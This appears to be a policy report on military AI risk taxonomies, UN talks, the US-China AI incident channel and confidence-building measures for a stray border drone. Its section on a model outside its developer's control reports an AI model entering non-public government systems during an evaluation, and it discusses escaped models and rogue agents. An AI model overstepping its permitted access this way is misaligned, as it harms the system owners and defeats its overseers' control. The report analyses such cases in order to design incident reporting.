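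### The Secretary-General's groups

In resolution 79/239, the Assembly asked for a report on states' views of military AI "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), known by its document number A/80/78, groups their concerns under five headings:

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| International peace and security | miscalculation, unintended escalation, an arms race, spread to non-state actors |
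| Technology | malfunctions, corrupted data, automation bias, errors in selecting targets, reliance on outside suppliers |
| Law and humanitarian concerns | indiscriminate force, unclear responsibility, less room for compassion |
| Misuse | cyberattacks, disinformation, deepfakes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI in nuclear command, help with making biological weapons |

The first two headings resemble the two halves of Puscas's taxonomy. Unlike Puscas, the Secretary-General gives law its own heading, so harm to civilians counts as a risk even if it causes no dispute between states. Armed groups appear under three headings, so three sets of officials could easily each assume that another was dealing with them.

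The report also classifies automation bias as technological and attributes it to "insufficiently trained human operators". A ministry that relied on this description would order more training, but training would have addressed only some of the causes of the Patriot shootdowns.

States often described the same feature of AI as both a benefit and a danger. They called speed a chief advantage but worried that it would leave less time for decisions. Some expected AI to make fewer errors than people and to help armies obey humanitarian law, while others feared that it would pick the wrong targets. The two sides may have had different uses in mind. A program that counts civilians in satellite images before a planned strike could well reduce harm, while one that proposes targets faster than officers can check them could increase it.

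The summary seldom links a view to a country, but governments have stated contrasting positions elsewhere. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the First Committee in 2025, describes AI as a technology that "can protect civilians and prevent wars" in the right hands and do the opposite in the wrong ones. At UNIDIR's consultations, a number of states, particularly from Latin America, welcomed AI for logistics and disaster relief but argued that anyone who wants AI to be "responsible" should not list greater lethality among its opportunities.

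The report's annex prints replies from only 31 member states, about a sixth of the UN's members, and from the European Union. All nine nuclear-armed states except the United States and North Korea replied in time. Egypt was the only African state that did.

### Eleven stages in three days

In resolution 80/58, the Assembly arranged three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva, which took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda, divides the central sessions by life cycle, the stages of an AI system from design and testing through use to withdrawal from service. The Assembly's resolutions name 11 stages:

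| Session | Stages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| First | pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing | quality and security of data, limits of testing, the role of companies |
| Second | deployment, use | human judgement, ways to override a system, compliance with the law, escalation |
| Third | sale, procurement, operation, decommissioning | illegal transfers, legal reviews, safe disposal |

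Other sessions dealt with terminology, nuclear and biological links, help for states with less expertise, and next steps. The life-cycle sessions took four and a half of the 18 scheduled hours.

Sorting by stage is useful mainly because it shows who can intervene and when. For the ship-recognition program that does badly in fog, a developer can add foggy images to the training data, and a tester can report the results for fog separately. The navy's buyers can refuse the program or insist on a fix. Once it is in service, a commander can restrict it to clear days, and crews can report the ships it misses. The earlier steps are usually cheaper, as Patriot's history suggests.

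Many states buy military AI from abroad, so the first five stages take place in another country and the purchase is the buyer's first real chance to intervene. Participants in UNIDIR's consultations worried about depending on foreign systems that don't suit local conditions. *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a brief based on Arguello's remarks in Geneva, recommends checks on suppliers, systems that outsiders can audit, and secure decommissioning. It also gives governments five questions to consider before they sign a contract. A buyer has the most influence before signing, because a supplier has less reason to share test results once it has been paid.

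The stages don't always come in order. A supplier may update a model that an army is already using, which in effect returns the system to development while it is still in the field. The old test results may then no longer apply. Decommissioning is also harder to define for software than for a tank, because an army can delete its copy of a model without affecting anyone else's.

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for UK policymakers on AI in general, uses fewer stages than the UN. It is by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Its three stages are design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term deployment and diffusion. The last stage covers effects that build up as a technology spreads through society. These effects have no obvious place in the UN's list,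 which follows a single system until its owner gets rid of it. But the British guide has no separate stage for sale or disposal, when weapons are most likely to reach people who should not have them. The UN's list is more useful to a procurement officer, and the British one to a government that wants to know how a whole technology may change its security.

Neither scheme deals well with risks that arise between rival forces. Two uncrewed boats that provoke each other in disputed waters could each pass every review from design to deployment, because the danger comes from how two systems with separate life cycles interact.

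The agenda partly made up for this. Among the questions on deployment and use, UNODA asked how states could keep AI tools from accelerating escalation. But a government can't answer that by examining only its own system. A rival may also become afraid before a system is deployed, for instance when it learns that another state is developing sensors to find its missile launchers. A life-cycle scheme would place that fear under development, where engineers could do little to reduce it except make the sensors less effective.

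### Who came to Geneva

Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the June exchanges as the first such gathering on military AI under UN auspices. Companies, researchers and campaigners could take part alongside states. The listed speakers included academics from China and Russia, a lawyer from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a Microsoft director, an official from Kenya's defence ministry and a co-founder of the drone maker ideaForge. Privacy International also took recommendations to the meeting, which it sets out in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026).

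The United States did not attend the talks, which covered targeting systems like Maven. American forces had used Maven against Iran earlier in the year. Other delegations could describe the dangers of such systems, but the government with the most recent large-scale experience of using one was not there to explain how its officers had checked the targets.

Many participants warned that faster decisions and software errors could cause unintended escalation and civilian deaths. Most of the discussion concerned conventional war, though many insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". Participants reached no consensus on measures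 but largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

The Assembly had asked UNODA to write a factual summary of the exchanges for the First Committee. Such a summary records what people said without committing any government to it, so states that disagree can accept it. The same document can therefore contain a proposal for a ban and a rejection of all bans, with no indication of what happens next.

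### The REAIM summits and regional priorities

Before the Assembly took up military AI, smaller groups of states discussed it outside the UN. The best known of these discussions are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also produced the Global Commission's report classifying risks by setting. GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) lists summits in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Seoul summit produced a Blueprint for Action, whose principles include obeying international law and guarding against malfunctions.

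Only 35 of the 80 states taking part at A Coruña signed the final recommendations, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Ermert, 2026), an article on the German technology site Heise. Two months earlier, 167 states had voted for resolution 80/58. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because it is easier for a government to vote for more talks than to sign recommendations on what it should do. Afina also found that many states preferred the UN as a place for governments to negotiate.

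States at the five regional consultations named broadly similar risks but prioritized them differently. African states concentrated on armed groups. Several states in West Asia and the Middle East were most concerned about AI and nuclear weapons, and there were fears that AI could speed up a conventional war in South Asia until one side used nuclear weapons. Many Latin American and Caribbean states wanted international talks to focus mainly on risks. Afina attended all five meetings, but she describes these positions with words like "many" and "a number of", so her account is more reliable on differences of emphasis than on any exact ranking.

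The UN's divisions fit the regions' main concerns badly. A life-cycle scheme covers armed groups mostly at the stages of sale and disposal, when an army's equipment might reach them, but many groups adapt commercial drones that were never military equipment. The Assembly has made its clearest demand on nuclear weapons in the resolution that most nuclear-armed states rejected. A state in either region could therefore take part in every session on military AI and hear fairly little about the danger it fears most.

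### Autumn 2026

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee approved a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The vote is a recommendation to the full Assembly, which adopted the two earlier texts in December. The separate resolution on autonomous weapons had similar support, from 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

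Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the June exchanges could lead to a single forum for military AI and related issues, though they expect fragmented existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. In a single forum, diplomats could discuss the targeting program and the drone it directs together. But if that forum worked by consensus, one state could hold up work on all these issues, whereas at present it can hold up the Convention without stopping the Assembly.

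Some states that resist UN talks are more willing to pay for research. In the summer of 2026, UNIDIR set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, and its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had contributed money. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre's projects include work on misuse by armed groups and on voluntary guidelines for companies. The United States and Russia both voted against resolution 80/58, but they may have been willing to fund the centre because it can't draft a treaty.

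## What counts as an incident between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident. Without a shared definition, an official in Washington who learns that an AI agent has broken into a Chinese network can't be sure whether to warn Beijing, and officials in Beijing can't be sure what it means if no warning comes.

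### From a position paper to a channel

China set out its concerns about military AI in a December 2021 position paper, which warned of "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts" (quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. To define an incident, each side would need technical experts to explain how a model fails and diplomats to explain how their government would react.

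In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two governments held no more official talks on AI for over two years after the talks in Geneva. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. China announced the dialogue as a result of the summit, but Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

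The talks began in New York in September, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and said it took place under the two countries' trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and the incident channel.

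If trade and finance officials also run the channel, it will suit incidents involving the companies that build AI models better than military ones, because these officials are used to dealing with such companies but don't command any weapons. The armed forces have separate talks. The presidents also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A working group of the two militaries met on that subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November, as the Chinese defence ministry confirmed in Global Times (2026).

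### The exchange due in November

Both governments promised another exchange on AI for November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met there on 19 November, so the governments may count that conversation as the exchange. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the channel, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session.

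Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but didn't mention military decisions.

Bessent's wording also left the scope of the principle unclear. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". An air-defence battery that shoots down a missile in automatic mode would violate the broader version but probably not the narrower one. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Nothing made public after the Shenzhen meeting defines an incident, so the September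 texts are still the best guide to what the channel covers.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The two governments announced the same arrangement in slightly different words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
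| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI. The term in the American text is not evidence that the channel covers only the most advanced systems. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, which would exclude a faulty drone or a simple image classifier. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text. The mismatch could cause trouble if a new administration drops the term and its lawyers have to work out what the text was meant to cover.

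Officials have given a few more hints about which incidents count. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Bessent described a direct way for each government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. "Serious" sets no threshold, and "its own models" could mean models that a country's companies built, models that its armed forces use or models running on its territory.

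EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still didn't specify what a government must report, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private.

### What silence means

A channel can mislead even when nobody uses it. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a government network. Before checking for a warning, they think it equally likely that Washington sent the agent and that it got there by accident. If Washington never sends a warning about a deliberate intrusion, and reports a share *r* of its accidents, then:

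P(deliberate, given no warning) = 0.5 ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *r*)]

If Washington reports 90 per cent of its accidents, silence should raise Beijing's estimate of a deliberate attack from 50 to 91 per cent. If Washington reports only 20 per cent, the estimate should rise to just 56 per cent. The danger is that American officials might think the channel is for rare emergencies and report one accident in five, while their Chinese counterparts expect to hear about nearly all of them. Beijing would then be 91 per cent sure of an attack when it should be only 56 per cent sure.

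A shared definition would reduce that error but couldn't remove it, because a government can't report an accident it hasn't noticed. If the definition were so broad that each side sent several alerts a day about minor faults, staff would soon stop treating them as urgent.

### A model outside its developer's control

The developer would often be the first to learn that a model had escaped its control. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model had done the same to a Chinese ministry, the ministry might have noticed before the company told Washington. An alert between governments depends on the developer telling its own government quickly.

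A government would have good reason to warn its rival about an intrusion the rival was likely to find anyway. Staying silent would save it little embarrassment and might make an accident look like espionage. It would have much less reason to give a warning if a model escaped control inside the government's own country, because the warning would reveal a failure, and perhaps a new capability, that the rival had no other way to discover.

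With a prompt warning, the rival could disconnect the affected servers, search for copies of the model and hold off retaliating. It could also learn from the warning which weaknesses the model had exploited and use them itself. A useful warning would need to cover which systems were affected and whether the model was still running, but not how the developers had trained it.

Deciding which of these cases qualify is harder. One test for loss of control is whether operators tried to stop a system and failed. The Australian case might not meet that test, because OpenAI may have been able to stop the model at any time. Yet a model that enters another government's computers without permission could alarm a rival. The channel may therefore need a threshold based on effects across borders, whether or not anyone lost control.

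### Cyberattacks by a third party

When criminals or another state use AI to attack a network, the victim usually finds out first, and the country whose company built the model may know nothing about it. Such attacks are a poor fit for the channel Bessent described, in which each government reports on its own models. If a criminal group in a third country attacked an American port with a Chinese open-weight model, the developer might have no record of the attack because the group would be running its own copy.

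In this case the United States could ask China, for example, whether the attackers were working for Beijing. China would deny it either way, so a denial alone would be weak evidence. China could make its answer more convincing by helping to trace the attackers or by shutting down any servers they had rented in China. But asking would also reveal that the United States had detected the intrusion and suspected China, which would be useful to Beijing if it was responsible.

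Reports of rogue AI agents over the summer helped put cyberattacks on the agenda for Xi's visit in September, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Each government already accuses the other of cyberattacks. After the May summit, Trump said he had raised the issue with Xi and that Xi had talked about American attacks. In November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Neither government is likely to report its own spying, so the channel would be more useful if it were limited to attacks that neither government ordered. One reason to include such attacks is that a third state might use them to set the two countries against each other.

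### Malfunctions and false alarms

A military system's malfunction may be visible to both sides. Suppose an uncrewed American boat stops obeying commands 20 kilometres from a Chinese patrol ship and heads towards it at 40 kilometres an hour. The two navies have 30 minutes to respond. The Americans would probably want to send a warning, since the Chinese captain will see the boat on radar anyway and may think it is attacking. The captain could then move away or disable the boat without treating it as the start of a battle. China might also try to capture the boat, and would learn that boats of that type can fail this way.

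Half an hour is very little time to get a message from one navy to the other through a finance ministry, so the militaries' own crisis links are a better route. It may also be unclear whether the boat's AI has failed or only its steering. If officers had to diagnose the fault before deciding which channel to use, they could lose most of the 30 minutes. The Chinese captain mainly needs to know where the boat is going and that nobody ordered it to go there.

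When an early warning system raises a false alarm, the state operating it believes it may be under attack and does not yet know there is an accident to report. It can only ask whether its rival has launched missiles, and the rival would say no even if it had. The denial might still help if officers already doubted the alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

Once officers know the alarm was false, they have strong reasons to keep quiet. A warning would reveal to the rival that their system makes mistakes, and might help it deceive the system in future. The incentive changes if the state has already moved missiles or put bombers on alert, because the rival may be watching those preparations without knowing what caused them. Explaining them could keep the rival from putting its own forces on alert in response. The rival would hardly care whether AI produced the false alarm, so existing nuclear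 crisis links seem better suited to this message than an AI channel.

The two governments could start with a narrow rule for the AI channel, such as requiring each to report any AI system that was affecting the other's networks, territory or forces without its government's authorisation, unless a faster military link was available. This rule would cover the events each side has most reason to report. It would exclude nuclear false alarms that the other side hadn't noticed. It would also exclude a dangerous model that hadn't yet crossed a border, which some safety researchers would regard as the most important case.

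### Regime security

Lonergan notes that China's government sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. On this view, a campaign of AI-generated articles that undermined the party could be a serious incident, even if it damaged no computers and involved no weapons. The United States might regard the same articles as free speech.

Beijing's account of the September summit also refers to preventing the "misuse and abuse of AI", which could cover political content as well as cyberattacks. If the channel used that definition, China could ask Washington to act against material that American law protects. The American government is also wary of broad commitments in general. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A definition limited to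 unauthorised intrusions and physical danger would avoid both problems, but China might feel that this left out one of its main concerns.

### Would anyone answer?

Lonergan argues for judging the channel as a confidence-building measure and not as arms control, because it doesn't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power between them or provide any means of enforcement or verification. She looks to American and Soviet experience for guidance but warns that AI and today's rivalry bring new difficulties.

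This standard is fair, because a warning about a runaway model could prevent a clash even if both countries kept racing to build better models. It is also hard to apply, because if no crisis occurs for five years, nobody will know whether the channel helped.

Sceptics doubt that China would pick up the phone. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, called the idea that it would "a heroic assumption, given past practice". At the time, the two countries were restoring military contacts that Beijing had suspended in August 2022. Carnegie said China had long withheld such contacts to show displeasure and then offered to resume them as a concession. It still welcomed the restored links and accepted that calls may reduce unintentional escalation. Its main objection was that calls can't resolve a deliberate confrontation, such as one over who controls the waters near China.

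The 2026 meetings are encouraging but don't answer this objection, because officials held them in fairly calm conditions. Placing the AI channel under trade consultations could even make it easier to suspend, since a tariff dispute might interrupt warnings about AI. The governments could reduce that danger by agreeing to keep the channel open whatever happens in the trade talks, but China has interrupted earlier contacts and could break such an agreement.

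The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, emphasises routine contact more. Its essay on the summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis occurs. Staff who exchange a test message every week will notice a broken link or an ambiguous translation while the stakes are low. They could also discuss past cases, such as the Australian intrusion, with each side explaining whether it would have sent an alert. This would reveal differences in their thresholds without exposing secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even these.

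Warnings can also mislead. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two countries have neither shared criteria for giving notice nor a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. A government could also send a false warning to pass off an attack as an accident. In the example of the American agent in a Chinese network, suppose Washington reported 90 per cent of its accidents but also falsely reported half of its deliberate intrusions as accidents. A warning would then lower Beijing's estimate of the probability that the intrusion was deliberate only from 50 to 36 per cent.

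A warning would be more credible if it included details that the other side could check. If Washington listed every server the agent had entered and explained how to remove the agent, Chinese engineers could confirm the list and shut it out. A government that was using an "accident" as cover for spying would have to give up the access it had gained, or leave some servers off the list and risk being caught.

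## One drone incident under each scheme, and the measures that follow

A warning that the other side can check would be as useful for a stray aircraft as for a network intrusion. Puscas imagines a surveillance drone that crosses a tense border because its vision system fails over cluttered terrain. For this example, we assume that the drone is unarmed, the two states are at peace and nobody ordered the crossing.

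| Sorting by | Question | Class of the incident | Measure it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did anyone mean this to happen? | accident | better testing |
| MIT's causal codes | Who or what acted, with what intent, and when? | AI, unintentional, after deployment | none in particular |
| Level of harm | Does it concern law, operations or strategy? | operational, and strategic if the neighbour reacts | testing; talks between the armed forces |
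| Setting | Which body of law applies? | peace and security | consultation under the UN Charter |
| Path to war | How could this start a war nobody wanted? | limits of machine learning | rules for encounters between autonomous systems |
| Source and effect | What failed, and what could follow? | safety fault, then escalation | more varied training data; a hotline |
| Life cycle | Who could have caught it, and when? | testing, then use | results for each terrain; a limit on flights near the border |
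| UN forum | Is it civilian AI, an autonomous weapon or other military AI? | other military AI | a complaint in the General Assembly's talks |

Most of these measures either make a crossing less likely or limit its consequences. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* makes a similar distinction for the United States and China, between "governance regimes" that prevent military AI crises and "preparedness regimes" that reduce their consequences. Border states need both because tests cannot cover all terrain.

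Sorting this incident by source and effect works well because it leads to both an engineering remedy and a diplomatic one. Sorting it by intent only classifies it as an accident, which could leave the whole problem to engineers. The MIT codes are too general to lead to any remedy.

During the crossing, the neighbour can't use any of the schemes with confidence. Its officers see an uncrewed aircraft on radar, but only the other side has most of the facts needed to classify the incident. At 120 kilometres an hour, the drone will be 10 kilometres inside the border after five minutes. Its operators may not know it has crossed. If they rely on the vision system to locate it, their screen may still show it on the correct side. They can't report a crossing they haven't noticed, so the neighbour needs a way to ask them about it.

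### Changing one fact at a time

| Cause of the crossing | Class | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The vision system failed | safety fault, with a risk of accidental escalation | testing; a hotline |
| Someone hacked the navigation | cybersecurity risk, and misuse by the attacker | secure navigation; shared evidence of the attack |
| An armed group flew the drone | misuse and proliferation | supply controls; help in finding the launch site |
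| A commander ordered the crossing | deliberate or inadvertent escalation | deterrence, or talks about thresholds |

If someone hacked the drone, training it on more terrain would waste money. Its owner would still want to tell the neighbour that nobody had ordered the crossing, but blaming a third party can sound like an excuse. Sharing evidence of the attack would help, although it might reveal how the drone navigates. If the neighbour's own jamming had diverted the drone, the neighbour might already know this and have reasons not to say so.

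The two governments can still use a hotline, even though the armed group won't answer one. The state from which the group launched the drone could deny owning the drone and offer to search the launch site. Its neighbour might believe the denial but still blame that state for letting the group operate there.

If a commander ordered the crossing, the incident's class depends on what the commander expected. A commander who wanted to photograph a new radar, and thought the neighbour would tolerate a short flight, risked inadvertent escalation. Earlier talks about what each side would tolerate might have prevented it. If the government wanted a confrontation, the escalation was deliberate. There was no misunderstanding to correct, and the government could use the hotline to pass off the flight as a malfunction.

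All four flights could look the same on radar, so a sensible first response can't depend on the class. Unless the drone was approaching something that needed immediate protection, the neighbour could track it and ask about it before deciding whether to shoot it down.

### Horowitz and Scharre's measures

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report offers 13 possible measures as ideas to examine, without endorsing any in particular:

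- For military AI in general, states could promote principles for responsible use, support unofficial "Track II" talks between academics, hold talks between armed forces and agree on a code of conduct.
- For the limits of machine learning, they could stress the importance of testing in public, explain how they test, set international testing standards and share civilian safety research. They could also agree on rules for incidents between autonomous systems, mark those systems to signal how autonomous they are and keep them out of certain areas.
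- For nuclear operations, they could promise human control over every launch decision and ban nuclear weapons on reusable uncrewed vehicles, such as bombers and submarines.

A drawback of measures that improve testing is that, if they succeed, an adversary's weapons will also work better. A state has to judge whether it is more afraid of reliable enemy weapons or unreliable ones. For an unarmed surveillance drone near a border, reliability is probably better for both sides.

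The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents fits the drone incident best. It would build on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and maritime prize law, which European states developed from the 12th century. Prize law told the captains of warships and privateers which ships they could attack, how to identify themselves and how to treat captured crews. Like a drone without a radio link, those captains had to act for long periods without new orders. A modern agreement could set rules for how uncrewed craft behave near each other, require states to share information about deployments in disputed areas, and provide a hotline for incidents.

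The best rules would be ones that a state harms itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Each state could also declare that its autonomous systems will fire only if fired upon. If every state did this and every system worked, none would fire first. But a system that mistook a flash of sunlight for gunfire could still start a fight while following its rule.

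Rules also fail when obeying them puts a military at too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to comply with prize law, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. The United States and China signed agreements on naval and air encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces continued.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a 2023 workshop at which CNAS tested the idea of an incidents agreement. Participants imagined a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030 and considered how it might develop under different confidence-building measures. The draft they discussed covered all uncrewed systems, because an observer can't tell from a distance whether a drone is autonomous or has a remote pilot. It also examined existing agreements, including a 2014 memorandum between the United States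 and China that relies on definitions of "military vessel" that seem to exclude uncrewed ones.

Such definitions can decide whether a rule applies. CNAS (2024) describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft. Those actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if that aircraft had carried a crew.

A follow-up report from CNAS (2024) says that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, but that verifiable ones extending existing air and maritime safety rules are promising. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, recommends standard signals for uncrewed systems, possible exclusion zones for armed ones, and a way to indicate that nobody is in control. A stray drone could broadcast such a signal much as a crewed aircraft signals a radio failure. But the drone would first have to detect that it was lost, and a government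 could fake the signal during a spying flight.

### Six measures for general-purpose models

The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop designed its measures for general-purpose models, so only some of them suit a drone. Shoker and colleagues describe six:

| Measure | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | find out who or what caused an escalation | the other side may not answer |
| Incident sharing | learn from failures and near-misses | no agreed meaning of "incident" |
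| Model, transparency and system cards | describe a model's uses, limits and test results | outsiders often can't verify them |
| Content provenance and watermarks | show where an image or text came from | people can remove or forge watermarks |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | look for dangerous abilities and rehearse crises | hard to arrange when trust is low |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | test whether models refuse dangerous requests | laws restrict some weapons data |

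Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. It could help here if testers from both countries tried to confuse the drone's vision system, but few armies would give a rival that much access.

Hotlines and incident sharing suit the drone incident much better. But in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had flown across the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One researcher attributed the refusal to people in the Chinese system trying to avoid blame for a mistake, which new equipment would not change. Shoker and colleagues suggest that joint exercises and incident sharing could show states that answering a call doesn't endanger their security.

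Content provenance measures, such as watermarks, would matter only if the dispute spread online. If someone circulated a fake video of the drone firing on a village, the neighbour might retaliate for an attack that never happened. Even then, a missing watermark would be little evidence that the video was real, because the forger could have used a tool that doesn't add one.

The workshop left out cyber risks on the grounds that they deserved a separate forum. A diplomat who used only this list would therefore be poorly prepared if someone had hacked the drone.

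### Borrowing from the Vienna Document

Several existing European measures could apply to military AI, as Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues. Miotto works for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members exchange military information under the Vienna Document. He recommends that states:

- include AI in the information they exchange about defence plans, research budgets and doctrine, and discuss it at their regular meetings;
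- use the procedure for hazardous military incidents when AI is involved, and discuss the incidents afterwards;
- share records of AI incidents over a secure network, including the location, the equipment and what went wrong;
- demonstrate new types of weapons and equipment that use AI, and discuss what observers saw.

The incident procedure fits the drone case almost exactly. The state whose forces are involved should inform the others, and any affected state can ask for an explanation through a designated contact point. The right to ask matters most when the operators don't know that their drone has crossed the border. Miotto gives nearly the same example, in which a drone's autonomous navigation fails and a rival mistakes its arrival for a hostile act.

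The Vienna Document doesn't cover military AI, and Miotto considers an update unlikely because of Russia's war against Ukraine. He therefore wants OSCE states to adopt the measures voluntarily and other regions to develop their own. There is some precedent for voluntary adoption. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary measures on cybersecurity, a field that also depends on secret software.

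He also suggests looking at hardware when a state won't reveal its software. A neighbour may care more about why a drone is patrolling the border than how well its AI works. This is convincing for a planned patrol, which the state can explain beforehand. But after an unexplained crossing, the neighbour needs to know whether the software failed, because that separates an accident from a provocation.

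### What diplomats would accept

In late May 2024, Puscas presented ten suggestions to delegates from a selection of UN member states, with every regional group represented. The delegates scored them from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for expected impact. The average scores for seven of the ten were:

| Suggestion | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
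| Publish good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Bring experts together to prevent proliferation and misuse | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Discuss scenarios that could escalate, between armed forces | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The other three concerned safety standards, civilian research, and legal reviews of weapons. Some suggestions had two versions with separate scores, such as national and international steps against proliferation.

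A national strategy was the most acceptable suggestion and one of the least demanding. It might reassure other governments generally, but it would not give the neighbour any information about the drone. Agreed principles for high-risk uses scored highest for impact but lower for acceptability, perhaps because they would involve a political commitment. Talks between armed forces scored well on both measures, and could produce a procedure for stray drones before anyone needed it.

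Puscas describes the results as illustrative. The consultation was so small that a gap of a tenth of a point means little, and the impact scores are diplomats' predictions. The list did not include a crisis hotline, although participants mentioned incident reporting and a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. The low score for a UN expert group may reflect worries about duplication and the limited staff of small delegations more than opposition to the measures.

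### Which classes the measures reach

| Class | Most relevant measures | Likely help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety faults | testing standards, safety research, incident records | considerable, if armies use the lessons |
| Attacks on AI systems | joint exercises, shared evidence | limited by secrecy |
| Misplaced trust in machines | system cards, exchanges on training | moderate |
| Miscalculation | military talks, information on doctrine, content provenance | considerable |
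| Accidental and inadvertent escalation | hotlines, incident rules, markings, off-limits areas | greatest |
| Nuclear risks | human control of launches, no uncrewed launch vehicles | useful but hard to verify |
| Structural pressure | information on plans and budgets | only if both sides prefer restraint |
| Proliferation and misuse | expert exchanges, tests of what models refuse | small against armed groups |
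| Civilian harm | exchanges on legal reviews | indirect |
| Deliberate escalation | none directly | very small |

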